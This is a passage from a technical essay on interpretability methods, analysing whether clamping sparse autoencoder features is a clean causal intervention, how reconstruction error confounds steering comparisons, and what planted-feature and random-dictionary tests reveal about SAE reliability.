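Llama 3.1 8B has a state of 4,096 dimensions, and the larger of the two dictionaries that Duan used with it has about 131,000 features. The minimum is then about 1.5% of the step. If every edit leaked equally, a step of 100 units would change the other features' linear readings by a root-mean-square of at least 1.5. The rank argument therefore rules out perfect isolation but allows edits that barely affect any one other feature. The total effect can still be considerable because there are so many other features.

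### What a threshold hides

The proof applies to linear readings, but an SAE's encoder also replaces readings below a threshold with zero, which can hide some of the leakage.

Suppose three features have decoder directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each feature's encoder vector equals its decoder direction. A step of one unit along any of these directions lowers the linear readings of the other two features by 0.5, the minimum the formula allows. In the state 3d₂, only feature 2 is active and the SAE reconstructs the state perfectly. Clamping feature 1 to a value of 4 moves the state to 4d₁ + 3d₂.

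| Feature | Linear reading, before → after | Activation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 → 2.5 | 0 → 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| 3 | −1.5 → −3.5 | 0 → 0 |

The change in feature 3 doesn't show because the feature stays below its threshold, but the fall in feature 2 does because that feature was already active. In general, leakage into an inactive feature is visible only when a push is strong enough to carry the feature over its threshold, while leakage between features that are active together is visible at any strength.

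The table also shows that feature 1 ends up at 2.5, even though the researcher clamped it to 4. Its linear reading started at −1.5, but the encoder gave its activation as 0, so the researcher added 4 units when reaching 4 required 5.5. The clamp fixed the number in the SAE's list of activations, but not the activation that the same SAE measures in the edited state. Since the shortfall depends on how far below the threshold the reading started, the prompt still influences the measured activation, and the clamp is a soft intervention on it. A feature that is active before and after the edit can also miss the clamp value, because the encoder measures exactly *c* only if wⱼ · dⱼ = 1 (or the feature was already at *c*), and standard SAE training doesn't guarantee this.

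The encoder's threshold also removes nothing from the state passed to later layers. Those layers have their own nonlinearities, which may filter out small amounts of interference but let large amounts through. If the later unit in the two-feature example were active only above 3, it would be inactive at its natural value of 2 and active at 4.25. Clamping feature 1 would then switch on a unit that ordinary variation in feature 1 might never have affected.

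### The reply from causal abstraction

To call an edit fat-handed, researchers need a list of separate variables that the edit should have left alone. In a neural network, it isn't obvious which variables belong on that list. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a more detailed one, lets researchers use variables that are spread across many parts of the network.

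The Stanford AI Lab explains the theory with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S, then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, S is 4 and the output is 9. For the input 4, 5, 6, S is 9 and the output is 15. If the network runs on the first input but with the second input's value of S, the hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 5 = 14. To test this with an *interchange intervention*, the researcher picks a part of the network that might hold S and copies its value from the second run into the first. An output of 14 is evidence that this part holds S.

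In Geiger and colleagues' formal version, one map translates the network's states into values of the simple model's variables, and another translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. The simple model is accurate if intervening on the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

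The theory doesn't require S to be a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues extend it from hard and soft interventions to interventionals because replacing a neuron's whole mechanism can't isolate a quantity that shares neurons with other quantities. In their example, setting the tens digit of a number to 9 turns 352 into 392 and 378 into 398. This is a hard intervention on the tens digit but not on the whole number, because the size of the change varies and the other digits still depend on their usual causes. In the ideal case, clamping a feature similarly moves the state h by a different amount in each context but always sets the feature to the same value.

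This changes the conclusion about the two-feature example. As long as both activations are positive, each state corresponds to exactly one pair of activations, so one can describe the example in terms of z₁ and z₂. In this description, the later unit's value, d₂ · h, is 0.6z₁ + z₂, and both features are causes of the unit. Raising feature 1 by 3.75 raises the unit's value by 0.6 × 3.75 = 2.25 because feature 1 influences it. The side effect is therefore mediated rather than parallel, so the edit isn't fat-handed.

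The reply depends on an accurate translation between the model's states and the features. Geiger and colleagues say that an SAE provides an exact translation only if it reconstructs the state perfectly. They note that this never happens in practice, so they treat SAEs as approximate translations.

Even an SAE that reconstructs every natural state perfectly can fail another of Geiger and colleagues' requirements, that the order of interventions on different variables shouldn't matter. If every natural state had only one active feature, the SAE with three features at 120 degrees would reconstruct them all perfectly, but the order would still matter. Starting again from 3d₂, a researcher could clamp feature 1 to 4, run the encoder on the new state, and then clamp feature 2 to 3. The measured activation of feature 2 has fallen to 1, so the second clamp adds 2d₂, and the final state is 4d₁ + 5d₂.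 In the opposite order, feature 2 is already at 3 and needs no change, so the final state is 4d₁ + 3d₂. Overwriting both activations in a single pass avoids the inconsistency, but only because the researcher doesn't measure the state between the two edits.

An approximate translation can be good enough for a particular purpose. Geiger and colleagues treat any proposed set of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, and its accuracy as a matter of degree. On this view, researchers need to test how well the simple model predicts the results of the edits to determine whether clamping is a clean intervention, because they can't determine this from the formula alone.

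### How much depends on the alignment

An *alignment* matches parts of the network to variables in the simple model. If researchers could find an alignment for any network and any proposed algorithm, finding one would show very little.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is the case when the alignment can be arbitrarily complex. Their theorem has five assumptions:

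- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has states that would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm and any network, there is an alignment under which interchange interventions always give the predicted result. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such an alignment from limited data, or that a learned one would work on new inputs.

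Their experiments suggest that learning such an alignment is often feasible. They used small language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear alignment, interchange interventions gave the predicted answer every time, even in untrained models with random weights. The method also found alignments for two trained models too small to have learned the task. Linear alignments came close to perfect accuracy only once a model had been fully trained.

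Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how models encode information. This partly supports feature editing, because an SAE edit moves the state along a straight line and so lacks the freedom that lets a nonlinear alignment fit almost anything. But the restriction to straight lines comes from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, and causal abstraction doesn't provide evidence for that hypothesis.

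Many clamping demonstrations don't test an alignment because they don't specify a simple model that predicts what should happen. A closer equivalent of the addition test would take a feature's activation on one prompt, write it into a run on another, and compare the output with a prediction made in advance. Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum can't be an interchange intervention, because none of the texts used to find that maximum produces such a value. Geiger and colleagues warn that steering may even push the state along a direction that has the same value for every possible input, and so plays no part in how the model distinguishes inputs. They conclude that an analysis based only on steering can show how to control a network's reasoning but will fail to uncover how it reasons.

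A researcher can also protect an alignment from refutation by deciding which edits count after seeing the results. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with an invented dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he eventually finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A's distribution, she takes this as proof that she was right.

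Her rule is circular because it counts an action as an intervention on B only when A's distribution stays the same, so the prediction can't fail, whether A causes B or B causes A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule every causal model that fits the observational data also passes every experimental test. They also show that several reasonable-sounding requirements for matching actions to interventions can't all hold without leading to this circularity.

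The same problem could arise with SAE features. Suppose someone claims that feature 1 has no influence on feature 2, clamps feature 1, and finds that a later measurement of feature 2 has changed. They could give up the claim, or say the clamp was fat-handed and try another edit. To make the claim testable, they need to specify beforehand what counts as setting feature 1, such as adding (c − z₁)d₁ at every position, and then accept the result.

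### One system, several sets of variables

A system may have more than one accurate description in terms of causal variables. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends a result by Peter Spirtes showing that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. Eberhardt proves this for systems of linear equations, then considers whether preferring simpler systems, or variables that people can intervene on, would help to choose between the descriptions.

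*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives two descriptions of a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. In the first, B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the output is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. In the second, D₁ is also 1 if the first two inputs match, but D₂ is computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Each description translates exactly into the other, since B₁ is the same as D₁, and B₂ is 1 when D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise.

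When all four inputs are 0, every other variable is 1, including the output. Setting B₁ to 0 while holding B₂ fixed changes the output to 0, but setting D₁ to 0 while holding D₂ fixed leaves the output at 1. Both interventions change the answer to "do the first two inputs match?" from yes to no, and each is hard and clean in its own description. Their effects differ because they hold different variables fixed. The intervention on D₁ also changes B₂, so someone using the first description would call it fat-handed.

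The two-feature example has the same ambiguity. One can describe the state (2, 1) by the activations z₁ and z₂, or by z₁ and the later unit's value, r = 0.6z₁ + z₂. Both descriptions are complete, and both measure feature 1 with the same encoder vector. But raising z₁ from 1.25 to 5 with everything else fixed means holding z₂ fixed in the first description and r fixed in the second, which requires different changes to the state.

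| What stays fixed | Direction of the edit | New state | z₂ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ | (1, 0) | (5.75, 1) | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| r | (0.8, −0.6) | (4.4, −0.8) | −1 | 2 |

Here z₂ is the linear reading, without the threshold. Both edits set feature 1 to 5, but they produce different states and may have very different effects on the output. Setting feature 1 to 5 is therefore as ambiguous as setting total cholesterol to medium. An SAE resolves the ambiguity by supplying a decoder direction, so the edit is clean only if that direction is the right one.

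The training objective that chooses the direction favors a simple description of the data, not a simple description of what causes what. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that several sparse decompositions can score about equally well on this objective. More varied data could narrow the choice among them. If two concepts always change together, no method can learn separate features for them from those changes, but examples in which only one changes can make it possible to tell them apart.

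Eberhardt's other criterion, the possibility of intervening, doesn't help much with a language model, because a researcher with access to the state can move it in any direction. The two edits in the table are equally easy to carry out. The first is a clean intervention on feature 1 under a dictionary that contains the direction (1, 0), but it is fat-handed under one that contains (0.8, −0.6).

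## Whether reconstruction error confounds steering results

Even when the decoder direction is right, a steering experiment can mislead if the researcher compares the wrong two runs. Editing a feature without adding back the error term *e* both moves the state along the feature's direction and deletes *e*, so either change could explain a difference in output from the unmodified model.

### Three comparisons

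Let ĥ be the SAE's reconstruction, so that h = ĥ + e, and let v be the intended change, which is (c − zⱼ)dⱼ for a clamp. As before, *F* is the function that maps the state to some measure of the output. Researchers could measure the effect of v in three ways.

| Comparison | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mismatched | F(ĥ + v) − F(h) |
| Error kept | F(h + v) − F(h) |
| Reconstruction only | F(ĥ + v) − F(ĥ) |

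The mismatched comparison sets an edited reconstruction against the model's ordinary output. Adding and subtracting F(ĥ) shows what goes into it:

F(ĥ + v) − F(h) = [F(ĥ + v) − F(ĥ)] + [F(ĥ) − F(h)]

The last bracket is the *substitution effect*, the change in output from running the model on the reconstruction without editing any features. In causal discovery, deleting the reconstruction error *e* would be called a parallel side effect, because it happens whatever value the feature takes. It makes the edit fat-handed even if every feature in the dictionary is a genuine variable.

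Suppose the state is a single number and F(u) = u², with an activation of 3, a reconstruction of 2.5 and an edit of +1.

| | No edit | Edit of +1 | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 3² = 9 | 4² = 16 | 7 |
| Error deleted | 2.5² = 6.25 | 3.5² = 12.25 | 6 |
| Effect of deleting the error | −2.75 | −3.75 | |

The error-kept comparison gives 7 and the reconstruction-only comparison gives 6. The mismatched comparison gives 12.25 − 9 = 3.25, which is 6 minus a substitution effect of 2.75. With a smaller edit of +0.3, the two matched comparisons give 1.89 and 1.59, but the mismatched one gives −1.16, so the researcher would conclude that the edit lowers the output when it raises it. Even an edit of zero would seem to have an effect of −2.75.

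The confound matters less when researchers compare features. On a given prompt, the substitution effect is the same whichever feature they edit, so it cancels when they subtract one feature's result from another's. It doesn't cancel if they rank features by the absolute size of the effect. For example, a substitution effect of −2.75 would make true effects of +3 and −1 appear as +0.25 and −3.75, which reverses their ranking.

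Both matched comparisons remove the confound, but they measure the edit from different starting points. In the example, their results differ by 2ev = 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. For any smooth *F*, the difference comes from an interaction between the error and the edit, and is approximately eᵀMv when *e* and *v* are small, where M is the matrix of *F*'s second derivatives. The two comparisons agree for every state, error and edit if and only if *F* is affine (a linear function plus a constant), because only then does a step have the same effect wherever it starts. The later layers of a transformer aren't affine, because they include attention, normalization and nonlinear MLPs.

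Making the edit smaller doesn't solve this. The slope of u² is 6 at the original activation and 5 at the reconstruction, so even a tiny edit has about a sixth less effect when applied to the reconstruction. A small substitution effect doesn't guarantee agreement either. If the reconstruction were −3 instead of 2.5, *F* would be 9 with or without the error term, but an edit of +1 would change the output by +7 from the original activation and by −5 from the reconstruction.

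Someone who wants to know what an edit does to the model people actually use should therefore keep the error. The reconstruction-only comparison is sound, but its result may not hold when the error is present. A researcher can also measure the interaction by running all four states in the table, which takes two more runs per prompt.

### Which comparison researchers make

The best-known steering experiments, those on Claude 3 Sonnet, keep the reconstruction error, as does any method that only adds a multiple of a decoder direction. Guo and colleagues include keeping the error in their definition of an intervention.

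In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the reconstruction-only comparison. They remove an active feature from the reconstruction of a Gemma 2 state and compare the resulting logits with those from the unedited reconstruction. They chose this baseline so that the two runs would differ only in whether the feature is present, explaining that using the original state would confound removing the feature with replacing the state. Their findings about how much a feature's effect varies between prompts therefore describe a model running on reconstructions.

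Other work is harder to classify. The steering formula that Arad and colleagues give leaves out the error term, so the ordinary model's output would be a mismatched baseline for it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, handles the error differently from test to test. Two of the tests ablate features and check whether simple classifiers trained to detect a concept still work. These tests add the error back so that the change is confined to the features being tested. One of them uses a linear classifier, whose raw score is an affine function of the state, so the two matched comparisons would agree exactly on that score.

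Another test, called RAVEL, was run without the reconstruction error. It takes feature activations from a prompt about Tokyo, writes them into a prompt about Paris, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The edit deletes the error as well as changing the features, so any damage to the model's knowledge that Parisians speak French could come from the deletion. Keeping the error lowered the scores, often by about 0.02 on the overall score, where a specially trained method reached 0.87.

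Karvonen and colleagues don't explain why keeping the error lowered the scores. The error term for "Paris" may contain some of the information that Paris is in France, which would counteract the edit. If so, deleting the error term makes the intervention more effective, but the higher score overstates what the edited features do on their own.

### How much the substitution changes the output

The confound matters only if replacing activations with their SAE reconstruction has a large effect compared with the edits themselves. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee measured this effect in the residual stream of GPT-2 small using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction caused about 2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as a random change of the same size. He called the errors pathological because,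 if they were only noise, they should change the predictions no more than a random change does.

The objection is that a random direction is a weak baseline. A model's states vary far more along some directions than others, and most of a random step's length lies along directions that hardly affect the output. If only 10 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions affected the output, for example, then on average 1.3% of a random step's squared length would fall in those ten, whereas the difference between two real states might lie mostly within them.

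Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the objection on about 2 million tokens of web text. They confirmed Gurnee's result that the SAE's error causes more divergence than random directions do. They then tried two stronger baselines, the difference between two real states from other texts and the difference between two artificial states with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both usually caused about as much divergence as the SAE's error. They also showed that an earlier attempt at a better baseline, which moved from the current state toward another one, inflates the effect because it partly erases the current state.

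Lee and Heimersheim conclude that the errors no longer look pathological, but they found considerable variation between layers that they did not explain. Related work suggests that real states have structure that a list of features misses. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that a random collection of SAE features did not behave like a real state. Real states are surrounded by plateaus, within which small changes barely affect the output. Artificial states lacked these plateaus even when they were built to match the statistics and geometry of the features.

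The outcome of the dispute over whether the SAE's error is unusually harmful for its length matters less for steering experiments than it may seem. The stronger baselines raised the figure used for comparison but did not change the divergence caused by the reconstruction itself. A mismatched comparison includes all of that divergence, whether or not another change of the same length would have done equal damage.

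*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a 2024 finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction errors can degrade a language model's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

A common benchmark score can make the damage from reconstruction error look small. "Loss recovered" rescales the model's prediction loss when it runs on the reconstruction, so that 0 is the loss after replacing the state with zeros and 1 is the original loss. If the original loss is 3.0, the loss on the reconstruction is 3.3 and the loss on zeros is 12, then the SAE recovers 8.7/9, or about 97%. But the added 0.3 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token has fallen by about 26%. The score also doesn't measure how probability shifts among the other possible tokens.

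More recent SAEs still leave substantial errors. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained a standard SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 32,768 features and about 128 active per token. The average squared length of the error was 16.2% of the average squared length of the state, so a typical error was about 40% as long as the state. If the active features were at right angles and contributed equally to the reconstruction, each would be about 8% as long as the state, and deleting the error would move the state roughly five times as far as ablating one feature.

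The error can also grow when the SAE receives unusual input. When Der and colleagues gave the same SAE the average state over a whole conversational turn instead of the state at one token, the error rose from 16.2% to 35.5%. An edited state is also unusual input, so the error may grow when a researcher runs that state through the SAE again.

A smaller error in the state doesn't always mean a smaller effect on the output. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares several kinds of SAE at a setting of 64 active features:

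| SAE | Normalized squared error | KL divergence (paper's scale) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 |

RouteSAE has a larger error than TopK but causes less divergence. The paper argues that ScopeSAE's high divergence doesn't indicate a bad reconstruction, because its SAE discards parts of the state that don't help predict the next token. This makes the correct token more likely and so moves the output away from the original model's. That may be a good defense of the SAE, but a mismatched comparison is still confounded, because better prediction distorts the measured effect of an edit as much as worse prediction would.

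Researchers can train SAEs to reduce the substitution effect directly. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short final stage of training on KL divergence significantly reduces that divergence. But the errors build up when researchers replace many layers at once. The same paper notes that the replacement models of the time, which used a variant of SAEs in place of every MLP layer, matched the original model's output in only about half of cases, even for fairly simple behaviors.

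Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that edits behave predictably. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examined how well the effects of features from six SAEs, all at one place in Google's Gemma 3 1B, predicted the model's behavior when the features were combined. Across three tasks, higher reconstruction error did not go with more predictions of the wrong sign (the correlations ranged from −0.11 to −0.01). Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed slightly worse than their best competitors but were much better at separating concepts.

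### What the error term contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the error is far from random, so its effects may not cancel over many prompts as random noise might. Using about 247,000 states from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted linear predictions of the error from the original state on some of the states and tested them on the rest. The predictions explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself. The figures for the vector were lower for larger SAEs and for SAEs with more active features.

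The error is by definition a function of the state, so some formula must predict it perfectly, but it is surprising that a linear one does so well. Engels and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. They ruled out the simpler explanation that SAEs merely make every reconstruction a little too short. If that were the case, the predicted error would point the same way as the state, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

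Larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same tokens as smaller ones. The substitution effect may therefore differ systematically between kinds of text, and averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove it. If a researcher tests one feature on text the SAE reconstructs well and another on text it reconstructs badly, a mismatched comparison could make the features look different when only the reconstruction errors differ.

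The part of the error that a linear formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew, with the number of active features held fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn than the predictable part does. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method for choosing the activations reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly affected the unpredictable part.

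These differences are modest, and they don't show what the unpredictable part is. However, when Engels and colleagues put one part at a time back into Gemma 2 9B, each recovered some of the lost accuracy, roughly in proportion to its size, so the later layers use information from both.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

Keeping the error term removes the confound but can make ablation incomplete. If the error term carries part of a concept, removing the matching feature leaves that part in the state, and the model may still use it.

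Suppose a later unit detects a concept by taking the dot product of the state with some vector, and is active when the result is above 2.5. On one prompt the result is 5, of which 2 comes from the feature named after the concept, 1.5 from other features, and 1.5 from the error term.

| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 5 (active) | 3 (active) |
| Error deleted | 3.5 (active) | 1.5 (inactive) |

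With the error in place, ablating the feature has no effect on the unit. The unit therefore doesn't need the feature on this prompt, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, or even that the feature contributes nothing. In the reconstruction-only comparison, ablating the feature does have an effect, but only because deleting the error has already removed the unit's reserve. The two matched comparisons have opposite results because they start from different states, and both results are correct for those states.

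Dictionaries probably miss parts of what models know. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They point out that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. So the part of a concept that one feature misses can lie in other features as well as in the error term.

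SAE training can even encourage this division. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use fewer active features on text about pigs if its "pig" feature also represents "mammal" there. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, where more specific features replace it. Ablating the S feature on a word in that 5% would do nothing, even with a perfect reconstruction.

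Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, give an example of an ablation that had no effect. They studied a feature in Google's first-generation Gemma 2B that was active on text about evolution and natural selection. Its highest natural activation on their test questions was about 11. One question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the feature was most active on the correct answer, A. Clamping the feature to zero left the probability of A above 0.99, and clamping it to −5 changed little. Between −18 and −20, the model switched to answer C, also with a probability above 0.99.

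The parts of a concept left in other features and the error could explain this pattern. In the invented example, reversing the feature so that it contributes −1 instead of 2 lowers the total to 2. This switches the unit off because the negative contribution cancels some of what the other features and the error supply. But such an edit no longer measures the feature's normal contribution.

The negative clamp may also have worked by disrupting the model. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the decoder directions of their chosen features with those of random features, the method became much less effective in Gemma 2 2B but not in the older model, which answered the bat question. That model also switched confidently to C, whereas a model that had simply lost the knowledge should have been guessing. So we can't conclude from the zero ablation that the model didn't use the concept, or from the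 negative clamp that it relied on this feature.

The classifier tests in *SAEBench* offer a partial check. If a classifier can still detect a concept after the researcher ablates all the features thought to represent it and adds the reconstruction error back, the ablation was incomplete. Detection doesn't prove that the language model uses the leftover information, but it is a reason not to treat a null result as evidence that the concept is unimportant.

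### Error terms as nodes in a circuit

Researchers can also measure what the error contributes instead of holding it fixed or deleting it. The causal graph in *Sparse Feature Circuits* has a node for each feature and one for each error term, at every token position and in every part of the model with an SAE.

The method estimates what an interchange intervention on each node would do, using pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output measure is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For an error node, the intervention copies the whole error vector from one input to the other. Doing this for every node would take too long, so the researchers estimate most effects from gradients and keep the nodes whose estimated effect is above a threshold. The features and the error add up to the exact state, so no part of the state is lost before this selection.

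"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests a circuit by setting every node outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance survives. On matching verbs to subjects, about 100 nodes were enough to preserve most of the performance of Pythia 70M, and about 500 were enough for Gemma 2 2B. Comparable neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to preserve half. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison makes the feature circuits look smaller than they are, because an error node counts as one node but holds an entire vector.

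Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the models and limited how well any circuit could perform, while removing those for the attention and MLP layers did less damage. The residual stream carries the accumulated output of all the earlier layers, so an error there can lose more information. Later work also keeps error nodes. Arora and colleagues include error terms in their SAE circuits when the terms' estimated effects are large enough, and Der and colleagues score their graphs by how much of the computation runs through features rather than error nodes.

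The same experiments give some reason to worry less about incomplete removal. Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance on the verb task, even when the researchers left all the error terms in place. The error terms were therefore necessary for good performance on this task but not sufficient. It would take a separate test to learn whether the same is true of a concept such as a London borough, for which the dictionary may have no feature. A large effect at an error node would show that the dictionary has missed something the model uses, but not what it has missed, because the node combines thousands of dimensions.

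## Tests with known features and random directions

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so when an edit works, researchers can't compare their feature with the true one. A direction that only partly overlaps with the right one might have produced the same text. Researchers can instead build an artificial model whose features they chose, or repeat an experiment with random directions to see whether the result changes.

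### An audit of planted features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network to compress 32 input features into a state with 8 dimensions and then restore them:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each input xᵢ is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column *i* of W is the direction that represents feature *i* in the state, so the weights give the true directions. Training penalized errors on some features more than on others. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well.

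Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the network's states. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest activations on each input. Bal matched each planted feature to the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, and counted the planted feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. With *k* = 4, the SAE recovered all 22 features in each of three training runs, with a precision of 1.00. With *k* = 13, precision was 0.11.

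Bal then edited the matched features. To test ablation, Bal used inputs that contained only the planted feature, set the matched SAE feature to zero, and divided the fall in the planted feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. To test steering, Bal used inputs without the planted feature, forced the matched SAE feature on, and calculated the same ratio using the rise in the planted feature's output. A ratio near 1 means that the edit changed the target output about as much as it changed the others on average.

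With *k* = 4, the median ablation ratio was about 169, so most edits were very precise. But the ratio was exactly zero for two of the 22 features, although both had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. With *k* = 13, the ratio was zero for 17 of the 22, because the matched SAE feature was inactive on all 500 inputs that contained the planted feature, so there was nothing to ablate.

The paper's abstract describes the 17 as features that had passed the recovery test, but a precision of 0.11 means that only two or three of the 22 can have passed. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a fully repeatable procedure, the *k* = 13 SAE recovered 18 features, three of which had no effect when ablated. The *k* = 4 SAE again recovered all 22, and two of those had no effect. The results from the retrained SAEs are a fairer test of whether a feature can match a known one well and still have no effect when ablated.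 They suggest that this is uncommon but does happen in good SAEs.

The weights show that the two failures in the good SAE had the same cause. In one, the network had stored planted features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.9998), which saves space if they rarely occur together. The SAE learned a single feature for both. Its decoder direction lies along the line they share, but its activation can't be negative, so it is active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Ablating it when only feature 8 is present therefore does nothing, even though the network represents feature 8 well. Pushing the state backward along this direction raises the output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as the average of the others.

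An ablation can therefore have no effect on a concept even when steering along the same direction controls it precisely. Negative clamping is also harder to interpret, because a researcher who had named this SAE feature after planted feature 1 might clamp it below zero to suppress that concept, which would turn on a different one.

Bal nearly missed this because of a sign error. The matching step did not account for sign, and the first version of the steering code always pushed in the positive direction. On a test model where the match pointed the opposite way, with a weight of −0.82, the measured effect was exactly 0.0. If the output starts at zero, a push of +1 takes it to −0.82, which the final ReLU turns back into zero. A push of −1 would have raised the output to 0.82.

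Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. GPT-2's true directions are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between the average states on the positive and negative prompts, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of the seven SAE features was never active on its concept. The median ablation ratio was 1.6, compared with 169 in the toy model. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. With only seven features and estimated directions, this is weak evidence about GPT-2, but it gives no reason to expect ablations in a real model to be as precise as in the toy model.

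### How many planted features SAEs recover

Perfect recovery in Bal's network may reflect how small it was. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the same number of features and a target of 20 active ones, so it had the right size and sparsity.

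When all the planted features were equally common, one of the four types of SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

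This means good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions, and the directions matter for clamping. A decoder direction that just meets the 0.8 standard still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the true direction. The edit therefore moves the state 0.75 units sideways for every unit it moves it along the true direction.

Active features interfere with one another more in the test by Korznikov and colleagues than they would in a real model, which makes the test harder in that respect. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only make recovery harder, since their planted features are independent of one another and real ones are not. If features have random directions and similar strengths, the interference from the other active features when reading one of them is roughly √(active features ÷ dimensions) of its strength. That is about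 45% in their test and would be about 26% for Gemma 2 2B, whose state has 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active features.

They also ran the four types of SAE on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. The average best cosine similarity ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, with TopK again scoring highest. The failure therefore occurs on more than one artificial data set, but the share of features recovered depends heavily on the setup, and 7–9% is not an estimate for language models.

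### Random dictionaries on a real model

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three kinds of SAE in which part of the dictionary stays random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction starts out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.
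- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors are random and never change, which largely fixes the texts that activate each feature. The thresholds and the decoder learn.

If a benchmark measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, trained SAEs should do much better on it than these baselines. The main results come from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. In the paper's headline figures, the baselines scored slightly lower than trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

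In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts will activate it. The probing test measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few SAE features. The causal editing test is RAVEL, which checks, for example, whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan.

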